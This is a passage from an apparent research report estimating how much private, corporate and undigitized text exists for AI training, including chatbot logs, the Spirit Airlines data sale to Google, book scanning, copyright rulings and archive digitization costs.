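| Closed platforms | Direct sum at the low end, traffic method at the high end | 150T | 350T | 800T |
| **All three** | | **2,000T** | **3,700T** | **9,000T** |

The middle estimate is about seven times the size of the indexed web before any filtering. Email accounts for two thirds of that estimate and most of the uncertainty. Better data on how many years of mail people keep would narrow the range more than another count of messages.

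### What the holders themselves cannot read

Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could use all of this text in one training run, because rival companies each control part of it. The companies that carry the text also can't read some of it.

End-to-end encryption is the main reason companies can't read many private messages. The sender's phone scrambles each message with a key that only the phones in the conversation can work out. The company's server passes along the scrambled version. The company can see who is writing to whom and when, but not the words. WhatsApp has encrypted messages this way by default since 2016, and iMessage does too. Meta began making this the default for personal chats on Messenger in 2023. WeChat and ordinary Telegram chats do not use end-to-end encryption.

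WhatsApp and iMessage account for at least half of all deliveries, and adding Meta's other apps brings the share to about three quarters. So the companies that run messaging services can probably read a quarter to a half of the 800T tokens, or 200T to 400T. Tencent, which owns WeChat, would have the largest readable share if it keeps the messages.

Many phones back up WhatsApp chats to the owner's Apple or Google account, and Educating Silicon notes that until quite recently these backups were unencrypted. That is partly why the blog counts 75% of all messages as stored on a company's servers. Users can now encrypt the backups, and Apple or Google holds the unencrypted ones, not Meta.

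Encryption does not stop the people in a conversation from sharing it, since their own phones hold the readable text. Researchers already collect chats this way, for example with the tool described in *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024), which lets people donate their WhatsApp data. Rosenfeld and colleagues paid students $12 each for the lengths and times of their messages, and each phone held about 58,000 messages. At that price per person, collecting a trillion tokens would take 2.4 million people and about $29 million. Actual conversations would probably cost much more, since the researchers found it hard to recruit students even without asking for the text. The other people in each chat have also not agreed to share their messages.

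Deleted text is unavailable to everyone. Snapchat deletes most messages after the recipient has seen them, other apps let users set messages to disappear after a certain time, and email providers eventually erase what users have moved to the trash. An estimate of the stock of text already accounts for deletion through the number of years it assumes text is kept, which is one reason to assume a short period for messages.

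Email providers can read most of what they store. Yahoo's researchers computed statistics from 16 billion emails of users who had opted in, using programs that ran on a protected cluster so that no person read the messages. Educating Silicon estimates Gmail alone at about 400T tokens, a third of its total for all email. The limits on using this text are mostly legal. When an employer pays Google or Microsoft to host its mail, the contract normally allows the host to use the mail only to provide the service, so only the employer can decide to release it.

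### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbots have created a new store of private writing. The company that runs a chatbot can read all of it, because the model has to process each message to answer it. The company's terms and the user's settings determine whether the company may train on that writing.

ChatGPT has the best public figures. Its users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 3.6 messages per weekly user per day. By August 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users, but OpenAI had not published a newer message count, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026). At the mid-2025 rate, a billion weekly users would send 3.6 billion messages a day.

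The real number is probably higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If every user's messages had increased by that much, the total would be 5.4 billion, but many users were already well past their first months in 2025. Other companies' chatbots add to this. Meta's assistant Muse, which launched in August, has over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada.

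The length of the messages matters more. Both estimates assume 50 words for an email, and at that length 3.6 billion messages a day would contain about 80T tokens of human writing a year. The total would be 10T if people wrote to chatbots as briefly as the students wrote on WhatsApp, and 250T if their messages were as long as the average Yahoo reply, at 153 words. The 80T figure is under a third of the yearly flow of instant messages and far less than the yearly flow of email. ChatGPT was much smaller before 2025, so its users have probably written not much more than 100T tokens in total.

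Chatbots write much more of the text in these conversations than users do. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46T tokens a year. If ChatGPT's replies now average 200 words, it writes about 330T tokens a year, four times as much as its users. Counting whole transcripts as human data would overstate the total fivefold, because the replies are synthetic by the usual definition.

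Separating users' text from the model's is easy because the company records who wrote what. But some of the text users enter is not their own, because they paste in articles, code and emails that may already exist elsewhere. The remaining messages often make little sense alone. For example, a request to make something shorter is useful for training only with the text the model had just written.

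## How much text do employers hold, and what is being sold?

Employers control most of what their staff write at work, including email, chat messages on services such as Microsoft Teams, documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Staff also file tickets, which are short records of a problem and what somebody did about it. Programmers keep their code in repositories, which store each past version and reviewers' comments on the changes. Call centers keep recordings of conversations with customers.

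Few companies disclose how much text they hold. The best measurement for one large employer comes from Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that shut down in May 2026. In August Google won Spirit's internal records at a bankruptcy auction for $10 million, and Spirit had to list what it was selling.

### Spirit's inventory

PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) describes the asset schedule attached to the August 14 sale agreement. The lot included 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, going back to 2018, and 500 million Teams records. It also included 17.1 million files from OneDrive and 20.6 million from SharePoint, Microsoft's services for personal and shared files. The rest of the listed data was 667,563 IT help desk tickets and 516 code repositories containing about 30 million lines.

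*Google entrena IA con 1.900 millones de correos de Spirit Airlines* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, gives a very different count of 1.9 billion emails. The lower number is better supported, because it appears in the August filing and reporters were still using it when the judge approved the sale in November.

The counts of 100 million and 1.9 billion emails could both be right if they measure different things. About 17,000 people lost their jobs at Spirit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs* (2026). Over a little more than eight years, 100 million emails is about 2 a day for each of them, and 1.9 billion is about 37. The previous section's estimates for all email were 2.7 written and 46 received per user per day, excluding spam. So the smaller figure may count each email once, and the larger may count the copy in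 every mailbox, which would mean the average email reached 19 people. This is only a guess, but an average that high is possible at an airline, where one notice can go to thousands of crew.

### From messages to tokens

At 50 words per email, as in the estimates for all email, and 10 words per Teams message, a little more than a typical WhatsApp message, the lower count gives:

100 million × 50 words + 500 million × 10 words = 10 billion words ≈ 12.5 billion tokens

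A training set of 15T tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's, would require the email and chat of 1,200 companies like Spirit. Those companies would employ about 20 million people, roughly one in eight American workers. Counting 1.9 billion emails for Spirit instead raises its total to 125 billion tokens and lowers the number of companies needed to 120.

The next table adds the records other than email and chat, using the lower email count. The counts come from the asset schedule, and the lengths are assumptions.

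| Material | Count | Assumed length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million | 50 words | 6.3 billion |
| Teams records | 500 million | 10 words | 6.3 billion |
| Files | 37.7 million | A quarter are text, with 1,000 words each | 12 billion |
| IT tickets | 667,563 | 100 words | 0.1 billion |
| Current code | 30 million lines | 10 tokens a line | 0.3 billion |
| Past code changes | 372,585 | 100 lines each | 0.4 billion |
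| **Sold to Google** | | | **25 billion** |
| Customer calls (left out) | 30.9 million | 5 minutes, 750 words | 29 billion |
| Customer chats (left out) | 15.8 million | 100 words | 2 billion |

The files are the least certain entry, because nobody has published how many are text documents and how many are photographs, spreadsheets or scans. If the assumption is about right, the files hold as much text as the email and chat combined.

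Spirit's largest body of words was probably its recorded customer calls, which Google did not buy. The schedule marks each row as included or not under the heading "Google's Data Purchase Request", so Google apparently chose to leave the calls out. Removing personal details from recordings of customers would have been much harder than removing them from spreadsheets.

### Duplicates and automatic mail

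Automatic messages and extra copies inflate these totals, as they do for email in general. Booking, maintenance and calendar software probably sends much of an airline's email, and replies often repeat the whole conversation below the new text.

Suppose that software sent half of Spirit's emails, that each remaining email exists in four copies, and that half of the Teams records are automatic notices or other entries that nobody typed. The next table shows how these assumptions affect email and chat under both counts. Its last row multiplies the tokens per Spirit employee by a billion, a round guess at how many people worldwide have a work email account.

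| | 100 million emails, as counted | 100 million, cleaned | 1.9 billion emails, as counted | 1.9 billion, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12.5 billion | 3.9 billion | 125 billion | 18 billion |
| Companies needed for 15T tokens | 1,200 | 3,800 | 120 | 830 |
| Price per million tokens | $800 | $2,600 | $80 | $560 |
| Scaled to a billion employees | 740T | 230T | 7,400T | 1,100T |

If the 100 million emails are already distinct messages, dividing them by four is a mistake and the cleaned total is about 6 billion tokens. Scaling up the 1.9 billion emails without cleaning them gives an impossible 7,400T tokens of work email and chat, when the middle estimate for all the world's stored email, private and professional, is 2,500T. Most of the 1.9 billion emails must therefore be copies or automatic messages, if the figure is right at all.

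Scaling by headcount probably understates the world total in one respect, because pilots, flight attendants and mechanics do most of their work away from a keyboard. A bank or law firm would have much more text per employee. But headcount scaling may also overstate the total, because Spirit kept the mail of former employees. Its 80,000 accounts are almost five times its final number of jobs, and a company with less turnover would have fewer old mailboxes per employee.

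The estimate for all email already includes work email, so only work chat and documents add to the total. Scaling up Spirit's records gives about 370T tokens of Teams chat and about 700T of files. If half of the chat is automatic and the average document exists in four copies or versions, about 360T remains, somewhat less than the unfiltered indexed web. This estimate rests on one airline and several guesses, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

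### Is most company data unstructured?

Companies that sell storage and analysis software often claim that 80% or 90% of business data is unstructured, meaning it is not in the rows and columns of a database. This figure doesn't show that companies have vast amounts of unread writing, though people quote it as if it did.

The split between structured and unstructured data in Spirit's inventory depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Its four largest databases had 21.3 billion rows: 7.5 billion transactions, 7.3 billion observations of competitors' fares, 3.5 billion records of how bookings built up before departure, and 3 billion records of passengers moved to other flights. Emails, Teams records and files came to 638 million, and 97% of the collection was structured when counted by item.

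The answer reverses if we count bytes. The four databases would take up about 2 terabytes at 100 bytes a row, and the files would take up 38 terabytes at an average of one megabyte each. So about 95% of the bytes are unstructured, and a vendor quoting 90% would be right. But 25 billion tokens of text take up 0.1 terabytes, or 0.25% of the total. The rest of the unstructured data is formatting, images and attachments.

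### Private code

Code is the easiest work record to compare with its public equivalent. Without duplicates, public code comes to somewhat under 1T tokens, while private code may amount to 10T to 30T. At 10 tokens a line, that range would mean 33,000 to 100,000 surviving lines of private code for each of the world's roughly 30 million professional programmers. Either figure is possible for someone who has worked for ten years, but nobody has counted.

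Spirit's 30 million lines of code are about 0.3 billion tokens, which allows a rough check. A total of 10T tokens would take 33,000 companies with as much code and as many employees as Spirit, or 570 million employees in all. Reaching 30T would take 1.7 billion employees, about half of the world's workers. Banks and software companies have far more code per employee than an airline, so 10T is believable, but 30T looks high.

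Spirit probably did not write all of its 30 million lines of code. The sale covers libraries, plugins and compilers, and companies often store copies of open-source libraries next to the programs that use them. Google would already have that code from the public web.

The history of the code may be more useful than its final version. The lot includes automated test results and 43,170 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) with descriptions and reviewers' comments. These records show what a programmer tried, what a colleague objected to and whether the corrected version worked. Public projects have similar records, but fewer of them concern the internal systems that companies run on.

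### What the price means

Google's $10 million works out at $800 per million tokens of email and chat, or $400 if the files and code are included. At those rates, a novel's worth of text would cost between $50 and $100. After cleaning, the price of the email and chat alone rises to about $2,600 per million tokens.

The ten million typists in the earlier calculation would produce 70T words a year. If each earned $30,000, their writing would cost about $3,400 per million tokens. Buying old work messages is therefore not much cheaper than paying people to type new ones, if the buyer cares only about the number of tokens. At Spirit's price, a 15T training set would cost $12 billion before cleaning and $38 billion after it.

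The calculation overstates the price of the text, because Google also bought billions of database rows. But it leaves out the cost of removing personal details, which Google has to pay on top of the $10 million. Running a language model over 25 billion tokens would cost about $25,000 at a dollar per million, so legal work and human checking are probably the larger expense.

Spirit's records amount to less than a thousandth of a 30T training set, so Google clearly did not want them for their volume. Their value depends on how they fit together, since a buyer can follow a delayed flight from the maintenance record to the messages about it, the decision, and the cost. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that experts expect the emails and chats to help train agents for professional tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a job in several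 steps, such as rebooking passengers.

### What Google agreed to in August

Spirit filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2025. US law allows a company in bankruptcy to sell its assets quickly and free of most earlier claims. The auction took place on Friday, August 14, 2026, and objections were due the following Monday. Mercor, a startup that supplies AI developers with data labeled by people, made the second-highest bid, $7.5 million.

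The agreement excluded 97.5 million customer profiles, the loyalty program, marketing lists, and customers' calls, chats and complaints. Spirit's banker said the data contained no personally identifiable information (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). But the purchase included 190 million passenger name records, which are bookings, and files on 175,658 current and former employees dating back to 1986, as well as 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms.

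The agreement relied on de-identification, the removal or alteration of details that would show whom a record is about. Before Google could receive the files, Spirit had to send them to an outside firm, which would de-identify them and certify the result under California's consumer privacy law and, for health information, a federal standard. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* reports that the firm had to be "acceptable to or designated by" Google, which also paid for the work.

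The cleaning also had to preserve what the agreement calls "referential integrity", which means replacing an employee's name with the same code everywhere so that one person's emails, shifts and pay stay linked. These links make the data useful but also make people easier to identify. The lot includes 5 million crew pairings, the sequences of flights that crews work. Someone who knows which flights a former colleague worked on a few dates could look for the only matching code and then read everything else filed under it.

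Google promised not to do this, but the August agreement let it pass the data to others who made the same promise, with no limit on how many times the data could change hands.

Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer who chairs an advertising industry group, noticed a contradiction. In antitrust disputes over sharing its search data with rivals, Google had argued, in Chapell's summary, that truly anonymizing data is almost impossible. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, because search queries and airline paperwork pose different risks. But Google's argument applies to any large set of linked records about individuals, which fairly describes what it was buying.

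### The union's objection and the final terms

The Association of Flight Attendants objected within days. Its main argument was that the deal's privacy protections were designed for consumers, although much of the data concerned employees (Hong 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Spirit had sold its personnel files but withheld its customer profiles. The union's lawyer, Charles Rubio, said the California standard "was built for customers" (Gizmodo, *Former Spirit Employees Aren't Happy About Its AI Deal With Google*).

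Google replied that it would receive no personal information, and the agreement did exclude whatever the law treats as personal data. The union answered that some records remain sensitive without a name. Its examples, in AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, include a disciplinary letter, a request for leave, a training failure and a Teams exchange about scheduling grievances. The union seems right, because even in a workforce of 17,000, a few details about a base, a date and an incident may be enough for colleagues to recognize someone.

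The union wanted the identifying information removed but did not ask the court to cancel the auction. Its members were still waiting for unpaid vacation and sick pay from the same bankruptcy. Springshot, a software supplier, objected that some of the data might be its own intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. Spirit was selling everything "as is", with no warranty against infringement, so Google would have borne part of that risk.

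CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction* explains that the hearing was moved from August 19 to September 9 after the union complained. It was later moved to October 14. Six days before that date, 121 members of Congress asked both companies to halt the deal. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) quotes their warning that removing names and addresses "does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous".

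The court also heard from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert whom bankruptcy law requires to report when a company puts consumers' information up for sale. Bradley, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, collected such reports from 141 court dockets between 2005 and 2020. In Spirit's case, the ombudsman found that the two companies had taken "consequential steps" to protect millions of consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. This did little to settle the main dispute, because the people objecting were employees.

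Employees got their protection by negotiating. The flight attendants' union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions did the same. Google had agreed to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, would review the cleaned data before the process was complete. This review addresses much of the concern about Google choosing the firm that cleans the data.

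Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17 and found that the procedures for preparing the data comply with data protection law. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that a risk remains each time anyone copies, licenses or steals the dataset. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk exists for any data whose protection depends partly on a promise. The new exclusions probably reduce the token count only slightly, because most of the text is ordinary email, chat and documents.

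### The wider trade in work records

Spirit's sale is the first of its size for AI training, and it gives other owners a price to compare with, though probably a low one. Matt Mickiewicz, an entrepreneur who drew attention to the filing on X, asked why OpenAI and Anthropic had not offered $30 million or more. Another user, Trent Krupp, guessed that the records were worth three to five times what Google paid. Neither cited comparable sales, and only two bids are public.

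Krupp also described how a broker could profit from such an auction by winning the records and then selling them to three to five AI developers. Unlike an aircraft, the same data can be sold many times. The agreement with Google bars Spirit from selling the records to anyone else, so part of the $10 million may be for keeping them from competitors. Mercor's backup agreement had the same terms on passing data to third parties, so it would not have prevented Mercor from reselling the records.

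Spirit kept back a list of its customers, with what each spent per year, and may still sell it to hotel and travel companies.

Other bankruptcies will produce similar collections. The satellite company Hughes filed for protection on August 2, 2026, and PPC Land expects the same kinds of assets in any failed technology or media business. But failed companies can supply only a small amount of text, because employers with 20 million staff in total would have to collapse and sell their records to yield 15T tokens. Most work records belong to companies that are still operating, which have much more to lose by selling them. Spirit's lot includes its pricing data, source code, contract drafts with the lawyers' changes, and advice on mergers. An airline that was still flying would not want its rivals, or a company that supplies them with AI, to see any of that.

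Makers of workplace software can also collect records without buying the company that produced them. PPC Land cites April 2026 research that found the average workplace app collects nearly 20 types of data, more than employees expect. Apps that take notes in meetings also capture conversations that would otherwise leave no text. PPC Land reports on a lawsuit alleging that one such app, Granola, recorded people without their consent to train AI models.

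Sellers of other kinds of text quote much higher prices. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million every year, six times the Spirit price. The chief executive of the New York Times has suggested that the paper's yearly cost of journalism, close to $2 billion, should be the minimum in licensing talks. But a buyer will care more about what the articles add to a model than about what they cost to produce.

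Reddit's management has also claimed that the site supplied about a third of one major model's training data. That share does not fit the estimates for a recent training set. Even the higher estimate of Reddit's output, 75 billion tokens a year, gives only 1.5 trillion tokens over twenty years, a tenth of a 15-trillion-token dataset. The claim could be true if the dataset was older and smaller, or if the developer repeated Reddit's text many times.

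Work records raise a worry that newspaper archives do not. The law firm Patterson Belknap suggests in *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* that training on companies' private data could speed up the automation of office jobs. Spirit's former employees would then have helped to train a substitute for people in their line of work. The $10 million goes to the bankrupt company, whose creditors have claims on it, and the people who wrote the emails receive no separate payment.

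## How many books, newspapers and archives remain undigitized or locked away?

Books are easier to count than email or company files, and the best-known count comes from Google, which was trying to scan every book in the world. *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) put the total at 129,864,880. Taycher, a Google engineer, started with nearly a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries and other sources, then merged records that described the same item, which left about 210 million items. Taycher then removed microfilm, maps, recordings and other items that are not printed and bound, leaving 146 million, and removed periodicals and government documents, leaving 130 million.

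Google counted each edition as a separate book, so the hardcover and paperback of one novel count as two books, as do two editions of *Hamlet* with different forewords. The total therefore overstates the amount of distinct text, but nobody knows by how much. But the count also omits 16 million bound volumes of periodicals and government documents, which may hold about 4T tokens if they are as long as the volumes in Harvard's library.

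### From books to tokens

Educating Silicon adds up to 4 million new books a year after 2010, including self-published ones, and arrives at about 180 million by 2024. At 90,000 words each:

180 million books × 90,000 words ≈ 16 trillion words ≈ 21T tokens

Mainstream publishers alone add only 0.5 to 1 million titles a year. Without the self-published books, the total would be about 140 million.

The average book length matters more. The lower of DeepMind's two averages is 120,000 tokens, or 90,000 words, per book. The higher one, 167,000 tokens, comes from a count of 20.5 million English books. Educating Silicon set it aside because it seemed to imply that the average book has over 500 pages.

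The higher figure of 167,000 tokens looks reasonable when compared with Harvard's scanned books. Their pages average 630 tokens, so a book of that length would have only 265 pages. The Harvard volumes that have any text average 247,000 tokens, but that is probably too high for books in general, because old books often have dense pages and a library may bind several short works together.

| Average length | 140 million books | 180 million books |
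|---|---|---|
| 120,000 tokens | 17T | 22T |
| 167,000 tokens | 23T | 30T |
| 247,000 tokens | 35T | 44T |

A middle value of 30T tokens is about the size of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed, and about 6% of the unfiltered indexed web. Books could therefore supply one large training run but could not replace the web as the main source of text. This comparison does not consider whether a token from a book teaches a model more than a token from a web page.

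### A million books from Harvard

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, retrieved the scans, analyzed the text and published most of it. Google listed 1,075,899 volumes, but about 71,000 had no pages to retrieve, perhaps because nobody had scanned them. The rest have 394 million pages, which come to 248 billion tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer or 312 billion with Mixtral's.

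At least 60% of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, and another third have no usable date. English accounts for 44% of the tokens, German for 17% and French for 14%. The team detected 379 languages, 230 of them with more than a million tokens each. A million tokens is only about eight novels, but it could make a noticeable difference for a language with almost no text online. Literature and language is the largest subject, with 24% of the volumes, followed by law with 13%.

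About 41,000 volumes, or 4%, are near-duplicates of another volume in the collection. The share would be much higher if several libraries' collections were combined, because research libraries tend to buy the same books.

The team found that 983,004 volumes, 91% of the list, are in the public domain, meaning no known copyright restricts them. These hold 242 billion tokens, about ten times the text Google bought from Spirit Airlines but less than 1% of a 30T training set. The 91% share is a poor guide to books in general, since most of the world's books are much newer than Harvard's. At launch, the license also prohibited commercial use, so a company selling access to a model would have needed separate permission.

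Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts images of print into text. Cargnelutti and colleagues compared two automatic scores of OCR quality, Google's own, which averaged 88.4, and an independent tool's, which averaged 88.2. Neither score is the percentage of letters read correctly. Both vary widely between volumes, and they differ by about ten points for books from the 18th and 20th centuries, a gap the team could not fully explain. The averages fit the team's impression from random samples that most of the text is fairly clean and a minority is poor.

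### Open, locked and never scanned

Harvard's release is the most open, because anyone who accepts the terms can download all of it. HathiTrust, a digital library that American universities run together, stores more than 18 million volumes, most of them from Google's scanning project. Anyone can read the roughly 40% that are in the public domain, about 7 million volumes, but HathiTrust restricts bulk downloads of the books Google scanned. So between 1 million and 7 million scanned books are open, depending on whether being readable online counts as open.

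Google said in 2019 that it had scanned 40 million books, and according to Educating Silicon, it has probably scanned few since. Google has the full text of all of them but shows the public only short extracts from most books still in copyright. HathiTrust's copies mostly duplicate Google's, so they add little to the total.

Publishers have the original digital files of many recent books. The best indication of how many such books exist comes from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books. The largest hold about 31 million, mostly recent e-books. Some of these are also in Google's collection, but nobody knows how many.

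These figures leave between 70 million and 140 million books that nobody has scanned. The lower number applies if there are 140 million books in total and the shadow libraries and Google have none in common. The higher number applies if there are 180 million in total and Google has scanned everything in the shadow libraries.

| Group | Books | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned and open | 1 to 7 million | 0.2T to 1.7T |
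| Digital but locked | 33 to 70 million | 4T to 14T |
| Never scanned | 70 to 140 million | 8T to 35T |

The estimate of unscanned books is probably too high, because national libraries in Europe and Asia have scanned books missing from these collections, and many self-published books exist as files that their authors hold.

### How AI companies obtain printed books

The clearest account of how a developer turns printed books into training data comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors filed in 2024 against the maker of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes two ways Anthropic acquired books.

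The company first used pirated books. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 of them. The company added at least 5 million copies from the shadow library LibGen later that year and at least 2 million from another shadow library in 2022.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal trouble as possible. He contacted a few publishers about licenses but let those talks lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them used, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them into PDFs with machine-readable text, and threw away the paper. Anthropic trained models on selections from this library and kept the scans it had decided not to use.

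SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) adds details from documents that the court later unsealed and the Washington Post reported on. The company called the work Project Panama, and vendors proposed scanning 500,000 to 2 million books in six months. At 2 million books every six months, one such program would take about 26 years to scan 105 million books, the midpoint of the range for unscanned books.

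Other buyers now seem to be doing the same. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a book they suspected an AI company was buying. The book ended up at an Amazon facility in Las Vegas, where Amazon scans books for training data and destroys them. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that used booksellers in several countries are getting mass orders from buyers who often do not identify themselves. One online shop in New York State went from about three orders a day to dozens. The sellers mostly suspect AI companies but have not identified all the buyers.

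A Dutch dealer in old books received a request for 3,001 titles and took it for spam. According to SmarterArticles, the request came from 2077AI, a group that describes itself as a nonprofit maker of open datasets. Most of the titles were academic books from 2020 and 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that the database company ISBNdb advertised bulk purchases of 1,000 to 1 million printed books for AI developers. After press coverage, ISBNdb withdrew the offer, called it a test of demand, and denied ever buying or scanning a book for AI training, according to 404 Media.

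Some booksellers think AI companies are working through lists of ISBNs, the identifying numbers that publishers print on books, because the very large orders never include rare books without one. The blog FlowingData quotes this theory from the same investigation that tracked the shipment to Las Vegas. If the booksellers are right, the companies will miss most older books. According to Taycher, publishers began using ISBNs in the mid-1960s and adopted them widely only in the 1970s, mostly in Western countries. Anthropic also says it does not buy rare or antiquarian books. Developers would probably have to get older text from libraries, which seldom let anyone cut up their only copy.

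### What the courts have decided

American law permits some copying without the owner's permission under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. In June 2025 Alsup reached a different conclusion for each of three activities:

1. Training language models on the books was fair use, because the purpose was highly transformative.
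2. Scanning the printed books that Anthropic had bought was fair use, because a searchable digital copy replaced each paper one and the company did not distribute it.
3. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, even though the company used some of those books for training.

SmarterArticles argues that the second conclusion rewards companies for destroying books, because a company that scanned a book and kept the paper would have two copies instead of one. This is a reasonable reading of the incentive, but Alsup was judging a company that discarded the paper, so the ruling doesn't establish that keeping it would be illegal.

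Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. Two days after Alsup's order, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on narrower grounds in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

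The first American appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct startup, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for holding that copyright protects the headnotes.

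It is unclear how far the ruling applies to books, because ROSS was building a rival research tool, while a language model trained on a novel does not usually replace the novel. The judges emphasized that the case did not concern generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

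The dispute over pirated copies also continues. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the law professor Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should not treat downloading from illegal sources as a separate use, and that the source of the books matters only to the question of market harm. Alsup had treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use, which is why the company lost on that point. For now, buying and scanning printed books has clearer legal support than downloading pirated copies, but that support rests on one trial judge's decision.

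### Newspapers, government archives and court files

National archives have digitized a much smaller share of their holdings than large research libraries have. The US National Archives holds about 13.5 billion pages of paper records and set a target of putting 500 million of them, under 4%, online by September 2026. The National Archives in London has digitized roughly 5% to 10% of its records. At 200 words a page, a typical length for an American court filing, the US records would contain about 3.6T tokens. The real figure could easily be half or double that, because the records include nearly empty forms as well as dense reports.

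Newspapers are further along. The British Library has around 450 million newspaper pages, and the British Newspaper Archive, a subscription site, has put more than 80 million pages online, almost a fifth as many. The US Library of Congress offers over 20 million pages of American newspapers free of charge. A newspaper page can have fewer than 1,000 words or more than 10,000. If the average is 5,000, the British collection alone would come to:

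450 million pages × 5,000 words ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 2.8T tokens

Newspapers copied each other's stories and printed the same agency reports, so the amount of distinct text is lower. The world's newspapers could still amount to several times the British figure.

American federal court files are already digital, but price is the obstacle to using the roughly 2.7T tokens in the courts' PACER system. At PACER's price per page, a full copy would cost a billion dollars, though it might cost somewhat less because PACER caps the charge for most single documents at $3. A free archive called RECAP has collected tens of millions of documents, about 1% of the total or 30 billion tokens. Many filings are standard forms and a surprising number are handwritten, which reduces the amount of useful text.

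Other countries publish less. Britain and Ireland publish about a million court documents, mostly judgments. Educating Silicon guesses that all the world's legal records come to tens of trillions of tokens. If that is right, they could hold as much text as all books combined, but with far more repetition.

### From paper to text

To turn paper into training data, someone first has to find the material, check whether it can be copied, and prepare it, which for an archive means opening boxes and removing staples. A scanner or camera then makes an image of each page. Software identifies the blocks and lines of text and converts them to characters. The last step is to remove page numbers and running headers, rejoin words split at the end of a line, and discard duplicates.

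Scanning accounts for most of the cost. SmarterArticles cites commercial prices from about 10 cents to £1.50 a page. The low end is for loose sheets fed automatically, which is why companies cut off the bindings. The high end is for fragile or bound volumes, whose pages somebody has to turn under a camera. Reading printed text with current software costs around a tenth of a cent a page, so a developer with the page images could reprocess Harvard's whole collection for about $400,000. Poor OCR in old scans is therefore a fairly minor problem for anyone who can get the images. Harvard did not release its images at launch, although it offered to share them with researchers and libraries.

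To make the costs easier to compare, the figures below are per million tokens. They are based on $10 for a used book, 167,000 tokens per book, 265 pages to scan at 10 cents each, and a dollar a page for archive records that need careful handling.

| Source | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Buying and cutting up a used book | $220 |
| Downloading PACER files at the full page price | $375 |
| Spirit Airlines' email and chat, before cleaning | $800 |
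| Scanning archive records by hand | $3,750 |
| Anthropic's settlement for pirated books | $18,000 |

At these prices, a developer could buy and scan 105 million books for about $4 billion, if copies of all of them were for sale. Archive records cost slightly more per token than paying people to type new text ($3,400), so a developer would want them only for what they contain.

Handwriting used to be much harder for software to read than print. In 2024 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries. The models misread 5.7% to 7% of characters and 8.9% to 15.9% of words, and did better than specialized software. When the researchers had a model correct a first transcription, errors fell to as low as 1.8% of characters and 3.5% of words. In late 2025 Humphries reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro misread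 under 2% of characters.

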